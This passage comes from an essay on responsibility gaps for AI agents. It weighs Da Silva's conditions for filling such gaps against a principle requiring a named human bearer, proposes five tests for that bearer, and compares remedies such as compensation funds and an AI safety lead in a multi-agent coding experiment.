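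Neither telling every coding agent that it was personally responsible for safety nor having the agents review one another's work closed the gap. Making one agent the safety lead, with permission to change any file, worked much better, raising the share of cases caught by an estimated 26 percentage points over an ordinary team, or 32 points if the manager agent also wrote a document setting out the safety requirements. Without the document, the lead's effect varied across models. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, combining the lead with the document was again the most reliable arrangement, but diffusion of responsibility explained the results less well.

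The safety lead was one of the eight coding agents, so it was no more a moral agent than the other seven. It had a job and the permissions to do it, which is a machine's version of a forward-looking duty. If a hospital used the software and it sent home a patient with sepsis, the family could not blame the lead, just as the tenant cannot blame the electricity agent. A company that named such an agent as the responsible party would violate P5, which requires a being that can have obligations.

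The experiment may still help in choosing which person to hold responsible. It suggests that responsibility does little good when everyone has it, and that whoever has it needs the power to change things. It tested only Claude models, and people may respond differently, although the human bystander studies that inspired it found a similar effect.

### When somebody should fill a gap

P5 requires someone to bear responsibility for everything an operational agent does, but Da Silva would have someone fill a responsibility gap only if six conditions hold. Filling a gap means that someone who is not fully responsible for a harm does part of what a fully responsible person would do, such as apologising or paying compensation.

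| Da Silva's condition | The tenant's injury |
|---|---|
| The harm, or the threat of it, is more than trivial | Met |
| The gap is unavoidable, or there are good reasons to let it arise | Met, if clerks would injure five times as many tenants |
| Somebody is able to address the harm | Partly met, since people can pay and explain but cannot reverse the injury |
| Addressing it would serve a purpose that responsibility serves, such as apology or compensation | Met |
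| There is a particular person whom others can fairly ask to do it | Met for the head of product, who can explain the agent's design; doubtful for the property manager |
| There is no other acceptable way to achieve the same good | Met for an explanation and an apology; not for money if an insurer pays |

The last two rows, which matter most, suggest that the head of product should explain and apologise to the tenant, but shouldn't have to pay if a compensation scheme can. People can't fill the gap by volunteering for blame either. Da Silva cites Kiener's argument that it is inappropriate to blame someone who did nothing wrong, and that anyone who did do wrong is already to blame.

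P5 and the six conditions seem to conflict over small harms. In one of Da Silva's examples, an AI tool that sets film rental prices occasionally overcharges someone by up to a dollar. Finding a person to answer for each dollar would cost more than it was worth, so Da Silva would leave that responsibility gap open, whereas P5 makes no exception. P5 could reduce the conflict by requiring one named person for the whole tool, which costs almost nothing. The expense comes from handling each complaint, and a sensible version of P5 could leave the trivial ones to an automatic refund.

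They differ more deeply over whether naming someone is good in itself. Hlynskyi considers an agent without a bearer illegitimate. Da Silva thinks that filling a gap always has a downside, because it asks someone to carry more than they are really responsible for, and that doing it merely because a harm without a culprit looks untidy would be "perverse". This argument is persuasive about assigning responsibility after a harm. But telling a head of product beforehand that any complaint will come to them is a small burden, and it may make them more careful.

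### Tests of closure

The ways in which naming someone can fail suggest five tests for whether it has worked:

1. The bearer is a moral agent who can understand a complaint and respond to it.
2. The bearer had the authority to prevent the harm.
3. The bearer knew about the risk or could have found out.
4. The person harmed can reach the bearer.
5. The burden on the bearer is in proportion to their part in the harm and to what they gain from the system.

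An AI safety lead fails the first test, and the middle manager with the symbolic job fails the second. The property manager, who knew little about what the agent did with the accounts it never referred, probably fails the third as well. The operator of the Matplotlib agent easily passes those three, since one person set it up, could have read its posts and could have switched it off. The operator fails only the fourth, by staying anonymous.

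The fifth test comes from another of Da Silva's cases, in which a team of doctors who can program builds an excellent diagnostic tool. The government allows it on the market only if one of them accepts responsibility for all the harm it does. Thousands of patients would benefit while one programmer carried the whole risk, which is unfair even though the programmer helped to build the tool. Da Silva also discusses a company that pollutes a water supply and pays an uninvolved after-hours cleaner to resign and make a large donation on its behalf. Himmelreich and Lawford-Smith, who devised the example, think this can be acceptable if the cleaner agrees freely. Da Silva disagrees, and notes that the cleaner can hand over the money but can't make the company's apology.

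The burden is easier to distribute fairly if one party pays for the harm and another answers for it. The electricity agent causes four grave injuries a year at £2 million each, or £8 million of damage. That would ruin almost any individual, but spread over 400,000 flats it comes to £20 a flat. It is reasonable to ask a well-paid head of product to attend four difficult meetings a year, and sharing that duty among the households would not be useful.

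The named person may also change jobs. Nguyen and colleagues found that accountability decays over time as developers hand systems over and the systems change. Suppose the head of product leaves and the agent injures a tenant a week later. The tenant can reach the successor, but the successor couldn't have changed a decision made two years before, and Da Silva points out that a new chief executive may be unable to give the reasons for what the company did. The firm should therefore keep a record of those reasons, and whoever takes over should review the decision and sign for it again. It would also help if the former head of product were still willing to talk to the tenant.

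A bearer can pass all five tests and still not be to blame. Passing them closes the deficit in answerability, but the culpability gap remains whenever nobody was at fault. P5 can therefore close only part of the deficit Hlynskyi describes.

The table applies the tests to the main remedies.

| Remedy | Capable bearer | Authority to prevent the harm | Knowledge of the risk | Within the victim's reach | Proportionate burden |
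|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A name on paper | Yes | No | Often not | Yes | No |
| Responsibility for whoever pressed start | Yes | Only over whether to start | In general terms | If anyone knows who it was | Not if they were following orders |
| A person who approves every action | Yes | Yes, formally | Seldom in time | Yes | No |
| An AI safety lead | No | Yes, within its permissions | It can often detect the risk | No | Does not apply |
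| Strict liability for the software firm | Yes, if companies can be moral agents | Yes | Yes | Through a court | Yes, if the firm has insurance |
| A no-fault compensation fund | None needed | Does not apply | Does not apply | Yes, for money | Yes, because many people share the cost |
| Strict answerability for all who contributed | Yes, often hundreds | Varies | Varies | Hard to know whom to ask | Usually light |
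| Volunteers who take responsibility | Yes | Varies | Varies | Only if they come forward | Depends on what they take on |
| A named person with real authority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if someone else pays compensation |
| Reserving the work for people | Yes | Yes | Usually | Usually | Yes for a careless clerk, but more tenants get hurt |

No single remedy gives the tenant everything, but several can be combined. A fund or an insurer could pay for the tenant's care, the head of product could explain what went wrong, and a safety lead among the software firm's agents could look for similar errors in other files. An individual who runs an OpenClaw agent at home has no head of product and probably no insurance, so a rule for individuals might need to require insurance, as the law does for drivers.

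The combination depends on the head of product having the authority that the table assumes. A good test is what happens when they refuse to sign. If they insist that the firm write to tenants a week before closing an account, and the firm agrees, three fewer people a year get hurt. If the firm finds somebody else to sign instead, the requirement has given the tenant only a name.
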